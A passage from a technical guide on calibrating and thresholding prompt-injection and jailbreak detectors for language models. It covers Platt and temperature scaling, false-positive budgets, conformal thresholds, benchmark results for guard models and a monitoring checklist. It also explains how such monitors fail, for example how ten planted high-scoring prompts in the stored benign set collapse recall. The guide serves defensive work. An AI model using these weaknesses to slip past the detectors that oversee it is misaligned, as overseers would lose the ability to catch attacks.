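Lipton and colleagues suggest a check that needs no new labels. The team using the classifier weights its labelled attacks and benign examples to match the estimated attack rate, then tests whether the weighted data resemble real traffic. If the two differ by more than chance would explain, something other than the class ratio has changed. The check could easily miss a change in attacks that make up only 1% of traffic, so the team still needs to label new traffic periodically.

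*Class and subclass probability re-estimation to adapt a classifier* relaxes the assumption by splitting each class into subclasses and re-estimating how common each one is. An attack classifier could treat direct commands, encoded instructions and role-play as separate subclasses. This would help if encoded attacks became more common, but not if attackers used a technique missing from the training data.

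### Temperature and Platt scaling

Calibration methods learn a correction from labelled examples that the classifier didn't train on. Temperature scaling has a single parameter, the temperature T, while Platt scaling also adds an offset:

temperature scaling: new log-odds = log-odds / T

Platt scaling: new log-odds = a × log-odds + b

Fitting means choosing T, or a and b, to minimise cross-entropy loss on the calibration set. With two classes, bias-corrected temperature scaling is the same as Platt scaling, and, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out, temperature scaling is Platt scaling with b set to zero.

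*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) made temperature scaling popular. It described the method as the simplest and fastest of those it compared, and often the most effective. But Shire and Kim's results showed that temperature scaling can't move a score across 0.5, so at any temperature the 90/10 classifier would still make 221 false positives per 1,000 benign inputs and 13 misses per 1,000 attacks.

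*The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) proves that temperature scaling is the only linear correction of the logits that never changes a predicted class. This is useful when a classifier's decisions are good and only its confidence is wrong, but it also means that temperature scaling does not reduce over-flagging.

Platt scaling can remove the fault. Suppose again that a network triples the log-odds in the worked example and outputs 3 × (evidence + 2.20). On a large calibration set with equal numbers of attacks and benign inputs, the best fit is a = 1/3 and b = −2.20, which removes the overconfidence and the shift. At a threshold of 0.5, the errors return to 67 of each kind per 1,000.

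A calibration set needs to include a reasonable number of the classifier's errors. Mattei and Loureiro show that if the classifier labels every calibration example correctly, the loss keeps falling as the temperature approaches zero, which pushes all scores towards 0 or 1. A detector with 99% accuracy has a 37% chance of making no errors on 100 examples. Mattei and Loureiro suggest keeping the temperature at 1 or above, or adding a little regularisation.

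Existing guard models are often poorly calibrated. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine guards on twelve datasets. The lowest average calibration error was 14.4% for prompts and 11.4% for responses, and Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard made most of their predictions with over 90% confidence. On a set of jailbreaks, WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% but a calibration error of 34.9%, so a correction fitted on ordinary prompts may not work for jailbreaks.

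Liu and colleagues found temperature scaling more useful for classifying responses and contextual calibration more useful for classifying prompts. Contextual calibration gives the guard an input without content, such as "N/A", and uses the resulting score to correct for the guard's bias towards one label. With two labels, the correction shifts the log-odds by a constant. It needs no labelled data, but it measures only the guard's own bias, not the attack rate in use.

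### The class ratio of the calibration set

The offset that Platt scaling learns depends on the share of attacks in the calibration set. These are the best fits for the network with tripled log-odds on three calibration sets that differ only in their class ratio:

| Share of attacks in the calibration set | a | b | Remaining excess in log-odds at a 1% attack rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1/3 | 0 | 6.79 |
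| 50% | 1/3 | −2.20 | 4.60 |
| 1% | 1/3 | −6.79 | 0 |

All three fits correct the overconfidence, but a calibration set split off from the training data has the same 90/10 ratio, so fitting on it corrects none of the shift. The scores would look calibrated on that set but still be far too high in use.

A team can calibrate on a set with many attacks and weight the examples to match real traffic. A random sample of 1,000 messages would contain only about 10 attacks at a 1% attack rate, too few for a reliable fit. Each attack gets a weight of π_use/π_cal and each benign example a weight of (1 − π_use)/(1 − π_cal), where π_use is the share of attacks in real traffic and π_cal is their share in the calibration set. For a balanced set and a 1% attack rate, the weights are 0.02 and 1.98. The team could also fit Platt scaling without weights and then apply the conversion formula, using π_cal in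 place of the training share. Neither method helps if the benign examples are unlike those in real traffic.

A team using another company's detector may not know the detector's training ratio or have a suitable calibration set. If the team knows the attack rate in use, it can apply a method from *Shift Happens* (Heiser, Allikivi and Kull, 2021). For two classes, the method adds the offset that makes the average score equal the attack rate. If that rate is exact, the correction never increases the average cross-entropy loss, whatever kind of change has taken place. Heiser and colleagues found that correcting with an approximate rate often reduced the loss too.

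Matching the average score to the attack rate in use can work much better than the conversion formula when scores are overconfident. For the network with tripled log-odds, the formula subtracts 6.79, which leaves about 630 false positives and 7 misses in the 10,000 messages. Matching the average score to 1% gives about 33 false positives and 39 misses, close to the result for a calibrated classifier.

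### Scores pinned at 0 or 1

ResponseGuard, which checks a model's answers to text and images for harmful content, has scores that are easy to calibrate. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) reports that scaling the scores with a single temperature reduced their calibration error from 4.3% to 1.5%. ResponseGuard computes its score in one step by comparing the input with learned examples of safe and harmful content, and its design limits the log-odds to between −10 and 10.

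Good calibration did not prevent false positives. When ResponseGuard checked answers after every sentence with a threshold of 0.5, it interrupted 28.5% of the harmless ones, and temperature scaling could not change that figure. The rate is probably high partly because the guard has another chance to make a mistake with each new sentence.

Na compared ResponseGuard with a guard that writes out its reasoning, typically about 238 tokens, before giving a verdict. That guard's scores were at 0 or 1 in 99.8% of cases. When the false-positive rate was limited to 1%, it kept only about a tenth of its recall, because its scores hardly distinguished confident mistakes from correct flags.

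In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) found the same problem in a version of Llama 3 8B that they fine-tuned to detect unsafe text. With reasoning, the model caught 76.9% of unsafe texts at the default threshold but also flagged 15.3% of safe ones. With thresholds set to flag 1% of safe texts, it caught 13.8% of unsafe texts with reasoning and 40.0% without. In one example, a model without this fine-tuning raised the probability it gave to "unsafe" for a safe prompt from 9% to 99% as it reasoned. Combining the scores produced with and without reasoning kept most of the benefits of each.

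No correction of the log-odds, such as subtracting 6.79 or dividing by a temperature, can change a score of exactly 0 or 1, because its log-odds are infinite. The results without reasoning suggest that reading the score before the model starts to reason may help.

Sometimes a score is exactly 1 only because of rounding. Many models run in bfloat16, a number format in which the largest value below 1 is about 0.996. At a 1% attack rate, a score of 0.9989 from the 90/10 classifier corresponds to an even chance of an attack, but bfloat16 would round it to 1. Teams can avoid this by converting the two logits to a more precise format before subtracting them, and by storing the resulting log-odds instead of the score. This won't recover precision already lost when the model computed the logits.

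## Choosing the threshold and keeping it valid

A team can derive its threshold from the relative harm of false positives and missed attacks, or from a false-positive budget, which is a limit on the share of benign inputs it will flag. A budget is easier to apply because it requires neither calibrated scores nor an estimate of the attack rate. Either kind of threshold can stop working when the benign traffic changes or when someone updates a model or adds a second detector.

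### A threshold from costs

When scores are calibrated and corrected for the attack rate in deployment, Elkan's rule gives the threshold with the lowest expected cost. It is the cost of a false positive divided by the sum of the costs of a false positive and a missed attack. If a false positive wastes $5 of someone's time and a missed attack does $100 of damage on average, the system should flag every input with at least a 5/105, or 4.8%, chance of being an attack.

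At a 1% attack rate, the worked example's 90/10 classifier produces log-odds that are 6.79 too high, so a true probability of 4.8% corresponds to an uncorrected score of 0.978. The table compares this threshold with three others on 10,000 messages, 100 of which are attacks.

| Threshold on the uncorrected score | False positives | Missed attacks | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2,190 | 1 | $11,100 |
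| 0.9 | 660 | 7 | $4,000 |
| 0.978 | 208 | 17 | $2,700 |
| 0.9989 | 12 | 51 | $5,200 |

The average damage from a missed attack is hard to estimate, because most injections achieve nothing but a rare one might empty a bank account. A moderate error in this estimate does limited harm. If the average damage were really $400, the 0.978 threshold would cost about 30% more than the best one. Poor calibration does more harm. If a network tripled all the log-odds, the same threshold would produce about 1,160 false positives and cost $6,200 instead of $2,700.

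### A threshold from a false-positive budget

To apply a budget of 1%, a team scores a sample of real benign traffic and sets the threshold at the score that only 1% of the sample reaches. These are the results for the worked example:

| Budget | Threshold after 50/50 training | Threshold after 90/10 training | Recall of both | Precision at a 1% attack rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.607 | 0.933 | 91% | 16% |
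| 1% | 0.923 | 0.991 | 75% | 43% |
| 0.1% | 0.9916 | 0.9991 | 46% | 82% |

The two classifiers rank inputs in the same order, so they have the same recall at every false-positive budget. Setting the threshold from a budget therefore cancels the constant that the training ratio adds to the log-odds, even if that ratio is unknown. This also works when the classifier is overconfident, because stretching the log-odds moves the benign scores and the threshold together.

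A team can base the size of the budget on its available staff. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) describes a security team that receives 50,000 emails a day, 1% of them phishing. A false-positive rate of 1% sends about 500 legitimate emails a day to its analysts, and a rate of 1.5% sends about 750.

An agent needs a limit on false positives per task, because one flag can stop the whole task. The AgentDojo tasks that Liu replayed had about 3.5 tool outputs each. If errors on different outputs were independent, wrongly flagging 1% of outputs would stop about 3% of tasks. Keeping wrongly stopped tasks below 1% would require wrongly flagging no more than about 0.3% of outputs.

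Choosing a budget implies a judgement about how much harm a missed attack does compared with a false alarm. At a 1% attack rate, the worked example's 1% budget minimises total harm if a missed attack does about eight times as much harm as a false alarm. A 0.1% budget would make sense only if a missed attack did slightly less harm than a false alarm. But if only 0.1% of inputs were attacks, the 0.1% budget would make sense if a missed attack did about eight times as much harm.

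The team also has to remove attacks from its sample. If it treated all its traffic as benign and flagged the top 1%, the false-positive rate would be only 0.4%, and recall would fall from 75% to 63%. Removing the attacks takes little labelling, because only the highest scores affect the threshold. With 10,000 messages, reviewers can start at the highest score and work down until they find 99 benign messages, which is 1% of the roughly 9,900 benign ones. In the worked example, they would read about 174 messages.

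### How much benign data a budget needs

If a classifier flags none of n benign inputs, its false-positive rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence (the exact limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/n)). Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 benign inputs with no false positives. The earlier figure of 3,700 was for a two-sided interval, which is stricter. One false positive raises the requirement to about 4,700 inputs, and two raise it to about 6,300. A team should plan for these larger numbers, because even a classifier with a true rate of 0.05% has only a 22% chance of flagging none of 3,000 benign inputs.

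The false-positive rate of a threshold set from a sample is also uncertain. With 1,000 benign scores, a 1% limit puts the threshold at the tenth-highest score, and the true false-positive rate there will usually be between 0.5% and 1.7%. With 100 scores the range is 0.03% to 3.6%, and with 10,000 it is 0.8% to 1.2%. With 1,000 scores, using the fifth-highest instead of the tenth gives 95% confidence that the true rate is within 1%. In the worked example, this would lower recall by about nine percentage points.

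### Conformal thresholds

Conformal calibration is a version of the same method with a formal guarantee. It compares the score s(x) of each new input with n benign calibration scores and computes

p(x) = (1 + number of calibration scores at or above s(x)) / (n + 1)

The system flags the input if p(x) is at most the budget. With 1,000 calibration scores and a 1% budget, it flags an input if no more than nine of those scores are at least as high as the input's own score. A new benign input from the same source is equally likely to take any rank among the 1,001 scores, so the chance of flagging it is at most 1%. A 1% budget requires at least 99 benign calibration examples and a 0.1% budget at least 999, because p(x) can't be smaller than 1/(n + 1).

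The guarantee covers only false positives, and it holds only on average across possible calibration sets. In a test with 100 calibration emails and a 1% budget, Bista and colleagues measured an average false-positive rate of 0.6% with a standard deviation of 0.6 percentage points, so an unlucky calibration set could easily push the rate over the budget. They recommend at least 1,000 examples.

Their main experiment used a fine-tuned BERT and two general-purpose models to separate phishing and spam from legitimate email. None of the emails were prompt injections, but the thresholding problem is the same. They compared a conformal threshold based on 2,000 legitimate emails with one tuned on validation data, both with a 1% false-positive budget.

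| Model | Distinct scores | Tuned threshold: false positives | Tuned threshold: recall | Conformal: false positives | Conformal: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1,176 | 0.8% | 99.6% | 0.6% | 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11 | 4.0% | 93.8% | 0.8% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 1.5% | 88.7% | 0.1% | 56.4% |

For BERT, the choice of method hardly matters. GPT-4o and Claude wrote their probabilities as text and used only ten or eleven values, so many emails had identical scores, and a threshold must flag all or none of the emails that share a score. For GPT-4o, the threshold just over the budget gave a false-positive rate of 1.5%, and the next one gave 0.1% but missed almost half the unwanted email. Ties probably also explain why Claude's tuned threshold exceeded its budget fourfold, since the sampling error on about 1,700 legitimate validation emails is far too small to explain it.

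Neither temperature scaling nor isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function from scores to probabilities, changed the decisions of either general-purpose model. Adding more positive examples to the fitting data made no difference either, and Bista and colleagues conclude that coarse scores limited control more than the class mix did. This is expected, because neither method can separate emails with the same score. Class mix doesn't affect the conformal threshold, because its calibration set contains no positives.

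Finer scores improved recall. Averaging three runs of GPT-4o with some randomness in its output gave 105 distinct scores instead of the 33 from a single such run, and raised recall from 28.5% to 73.2% at a false-positive rate of about 0.5%. Breaking ties at random gave a recall of 80.0%, but 17.2% of decisions depended on the random draw, which would be hard to explain to a user whose email was blocked.

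Bista and colleagues also propose different actions at different values of p(x): automatic blocking up to 0.005, review by a specialist up to 0.01 and review by an analyst up to 0.10. Separating blocking from review is sensible, but the 0.10 limit is generous because it would send up to 10% of legitimate email to a reviewer, or nearly 5,000 emails a day in their example.

### What detectors catch at low false-positive rates

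Jacob and colleagues argue for testing detectors at fixed low false-positive rates because results at the default threshold can hide how little a detector catches at a tolerable rate. They moved the threshold of Meta's Prompt Guard on their own benchmark:

| Threshold | False-positive rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.9% | 22.8% |
| 0.999 | 1.8% | 17.0% |
| 0.99988 | 1.0% | 12.8% |

Meta had reported 71% recall at a 1% false-positive rate on its own data. The threshold of 0.99988 is also so close to 1 that a system storing scores in a low-precision number format could not apply it.

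AUC is a poor substitute for measuring recall at a low false-positive rate. Prompt Guard had a higher AUC than InjecGuard (0.874 against 0.765) but caught fewer attacks at a 1% false-positive rate (12.8% against 20.4%). When Jacob and colleagues trained their own detector, based on Llama 3.1 8B, on 20,000 examples instead of 1,000, its AUC rose only from 0.981 to 0.998, but its recall at a 1% false-positive rate rose from 62.0% to 94.8%.

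Even this detector loses much of its recall at stricter false-positive limits. It caught 87.8% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 0.5%, 65.3% at 0.1% and 47.5% at 0.05%. A version based on DeBERTa-v3, the usual choice for attack classifiers, caught 43.2% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 1% and 31.5% at 0.1%, and had no usable threshold for 0.05%. Jacob and colleagues chose all these thresholds on the test data, so a deployed detector would probably do somewhat worse. They later recommended using validation data instead.

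In October 2026, Liu applied the same kind of test to detectors for agents. The table shows how often each of seven detectors flagged harmless AgentDojo outputs at its default threshold, followed by its recall on three benchmarks with the false-positive rate fixed at 1%.

| Detector | False positives by default | Recall on AgentDojo | Recall on τ-bench | Recall on BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
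| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
| JasperLS | 78.5% | 23.4% | 18.7% | 4.9% |

PIGuard catches about three-quarters of the AgentDojo attacks at its default threshold, but only one in fifty when the false-positive rate is held to 1%. No threshold makes PIGuard or ProtectAI's detector useful on AgentDojo, because many harmless outputs score as high as the attacks. Prismor over-flags less and has a usable threshold on AgentDojo, but not on the other two benchmarks.

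Liu found that training data explains much of this. PIGuard's training set included 1,116 full BIPIA inputs. Horizon-Labs's training set contained documents and tool responses with planted instructions, and Liu found none of its attacks in any of the three benchmarks.

The recall figures are optimistic because Liu set each threshold on the same harmless outputs used to measure the false-positive rate. For AgentDojo, 1% of the 585 harmless outputs is about six, so a few unusual outputs can determine the threshold. An attacker who adapts to a detector would lower its recall further.

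### Moving a threshold to new data

A threshold keeps the same false-positive rate only if the benign inputs stay similar. In the leave-one-dataset-out tests in *When Benchmarks Lie*, a threshold of 0.5 flagged 0.4% of Dolly instructions, 2.0% of OpenOrca instructions, 7.6% of a third collection of prompts and 17.4% of Enron emails.

The best threshold also varied between datasets, from 0.01 for BIPIA and deepset to 0.73 for jayavibhav. This range exaggerates the problem. The thresholds appear to be those that maximise F1, and 95% of the BIPIA examples in this benchmark are attacks, so flagging nearly everything there gives a high F1. This explains deepset's low threshold less well, because only 37% of its examples are attacks. Each dataset also had its own classifier, trained on all the others.

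Setting a threshold on tidy research prompts and then applying it to real users' prompts is especially risky. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested jailbreak detectors that mostly read a language model's internal activations or gradients. They set each threshold to flag 5% of 200 Dolly prompts, then applied it to ToxicChat, a collection of prompts from real users. One detector, MTK, flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of the benign ToxicChat prompts, depending on the language model it was reading.

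With only 200 calibration prompts, chance could raise the false-positive rate to about 9%, but most results were higher. Calibrating MTK on equally small samples of ToxicChat gave lower rates, so the source of the prompts mattered more than their number. On WildChat, another collection from real users, the thresholds set on Dolly exceeded the budget in 19 of 20 combinations of detector and model. Removing prompts with obvious signs of a jailbreak barely changed this result.

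Recalibrating on ToxicChat brought the false-positive rate back close to 5% but greatly reduced recall. MTK's average recall across twelve jailbreak families fell from 96.5% to 57.0% with Llama 2 and from 93.3% to 74.2% with Llama 3. When the false-positive rate was limited to 1%, none of the detectors that use model internals averaged more than 41.6% recall, although their average AUC was as high as 0.962.

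Recall can also change sharply with a small shift in the threshold. For one family of attacks on Llama 2, MTK caught 11.4% at a false-positive rate of 5.4% and 100% at 7.6%, because the attacks' scores lay close together just below the first threshold. Before choosing a threshold, a team should check recall for each attack family slightly above and below its false-positive budget.

Conformal thresholds have the same weakness. When Bista and colleagues calibrated BERT on Enron emails and tested it on legitimate emails from the SpamAssassin collection, it flagged 2.1% of them instead of 1%.

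### After a model update

A probe that reads a language model's activations can fail when that model is replaced. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained probes to detect harmful prompts and set their thresholds to flag 1% of benign prompts. They then replaced each model with a later public version without changing the probe or threshold.

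The false-positive rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons and fell by more than half in one. The largest increase, from 1.01% to 15.12%, occurred when Mistral 7B's instruction-tuned version replaced the base model. In the comparison where the rate fell by more than half, an update from one instruction-tuned Mistral to the next, recall also dropped, from 73.8% to 36.5%. AUC never changed by more than 0.0058, so a team that monitored only AUC would have missed these changes.

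Nine of the ten increases came from updates that started with a base model, and few products use base models directly. Among the eight updates between instruction-tuned versions, one doubled the false-positive rate and one cut it. The input format also differed between many of these comparisons, so the type of update may not be the only reason for the difference.

The failures resemble the effect of a skewed class ratio because the benign scores mostly shift while the ranking stays nearly intact. In 90.5% of 63 cases, changes in the mean and spread of the benign scores accounted for the new false-positive rate to within a factor of 1.5. The change in the mean alone did so in 73.0%.

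A simple remedy is to score 1,000 stored benign prompts again with the new model and use them to reset the threshold, which brought the false-positive rate back to between 0.98% and 1.02%. Counting how many of the stored prompts reached the old threshold before and after an update also identified 93.6% of the cases in which the false-positive rate had doubled or halved, while criteria based on AUC identified 1.9%.

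However, the stored prompts need protection. When Shire and Kim added ten high-scoring harmful prompts to the set of 1,000, the reset threshold caught at most 1.7% of attacks. The threshold for a 1% budget is the tenth-highest score, and the planted prompts had the ten highest scores.

Resetting the threshold from unlabelled live traffic is risky even without a deliberate attack. Shire and Kim tested a method that keeps the threshold at the same rank among recent scores. When the share of harmful prompts rose from 1% to 5%, the method raised the threshold so far that recall fell to between 20% and 32%.

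Retraining a classifier changes its scores and can move the best threshold a long way, as it did between the PIDS-Bench training runs. Changing the assistant behind the classifier doesn't affect the scores if the classifier reads only text.

### Several detectors at once

If a system blocks any text that at least one of its detectors flags, the detectors' false positives add up. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) calibrated each detector in its email challenge to flag less than 5% of a set of fairly short benign texts. It later tested the same thresholds on 1,000 Enron emails, which are longer and contain many ordinary instructions, such as requests to send a report.

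| Detector | Enron emails flagged |
|---|---|
| Microsoft's text classifier | 0.0% |
| TaskTracker, reading Phi-3's activations | 4.0% |
| TaskTracker, reading Phi-4's activations | 5.7% |
| A language model acting as judge | 5.0% |
| Any of the four | 10.0% |

If the detectors' errors had been independent, the combination would have flagged 14% of the emails rather than 10%, so the detectors made some of the same mistakes. Abdelnabi and colleagues consider 10% too high for deployment without further calibration. But the combination made attacks much harder. In the challenge's second phase, no submission got past all the defences when GPT-4o-mini was the assistant.

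A team can keep the combined false-positive rate of four detectors within 1% by limiting each to 0.25%, however much their errors overlap. If the overlap is large, the combined rate will be well below 1%, so the thresholds will be stricter than necessary. The team can avoid this by calibrating the four as a single detector. It computes a conformal p-value from each detector, keeps the smallest for each input, and uses a separate benign sample to set the threshold for that smallest value.

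### A checklist for release and monitoring

The figures below come from the worked example with a 1% budget, a 1% attack rate and 10,000 messages a day.

1. Before release, finish every change to the classifier, its input template and the way it splits long documents. Then set the threshold on recent benign traffic and measure the false-positive rate on a different sample. Report it separately for each application and type of input.

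2. Measure recall at the chosen budget for each family of attack. If it is too low, return to the training data or try another detector, because changing the threshold will only trade one error for the other.

3. Log the log-odds of every input, the threshold, the classifier's version, the application and the type of input. If privacy rules allow, keep the text of flagged inputs and of a small random sample of the rest. For agents, record whether a flag stopped the task.

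4. Watch the number of flags. About 174 a day is normal in the example, and random variation would rarely take it below 134 or above 214. Real traffic varies more than this, so a team should base its own limits on several weeks of logs.

5. Relabel a random sample of flagged inputs every week. About 43% should be attacks. If the number of flags rises and this share falls, the benign traffic has probably changed, while a rise in both suggests more attacks. Multiplying the number of flags by the benign share of the sample, then dividing by the total traffic, gives a good estimate of the false-positive rate when attacks are rare.

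6. Relabel some inputs that score just below the threshold as well. In the example, about 244 messages a day score between 0.961 and 0.991, and they include 13 of the 25 missed attacks. A smaller random sample of low-scoring inputs is still necessary, since a new kind of attack may score near zero.

7. Keep a stored set of several thousand reviewed benign inputs and restrict who can change it. Before every reset, read the highest-scoring 1% of its entries, which is 50 out of 5,000, because those entries determine the threshold and a planted attack would probably be among them.

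8. Score the stored set again and reset the threshold after retraining the classifier, changing its numerical precision or input template, or replacing a model whose activations it reads. A new application, language or tool also requires fresh benign examples, and adding a detector requires recalibrating the whole combination.

9. Between such changes, reset the threshold when the reviewed false-positive rate is clearly over budget, but find out first which inputs are responsible. If one new tool produces most of the false positives, benign training examples from that tool are a better remedy than a higher threshold for everything else.
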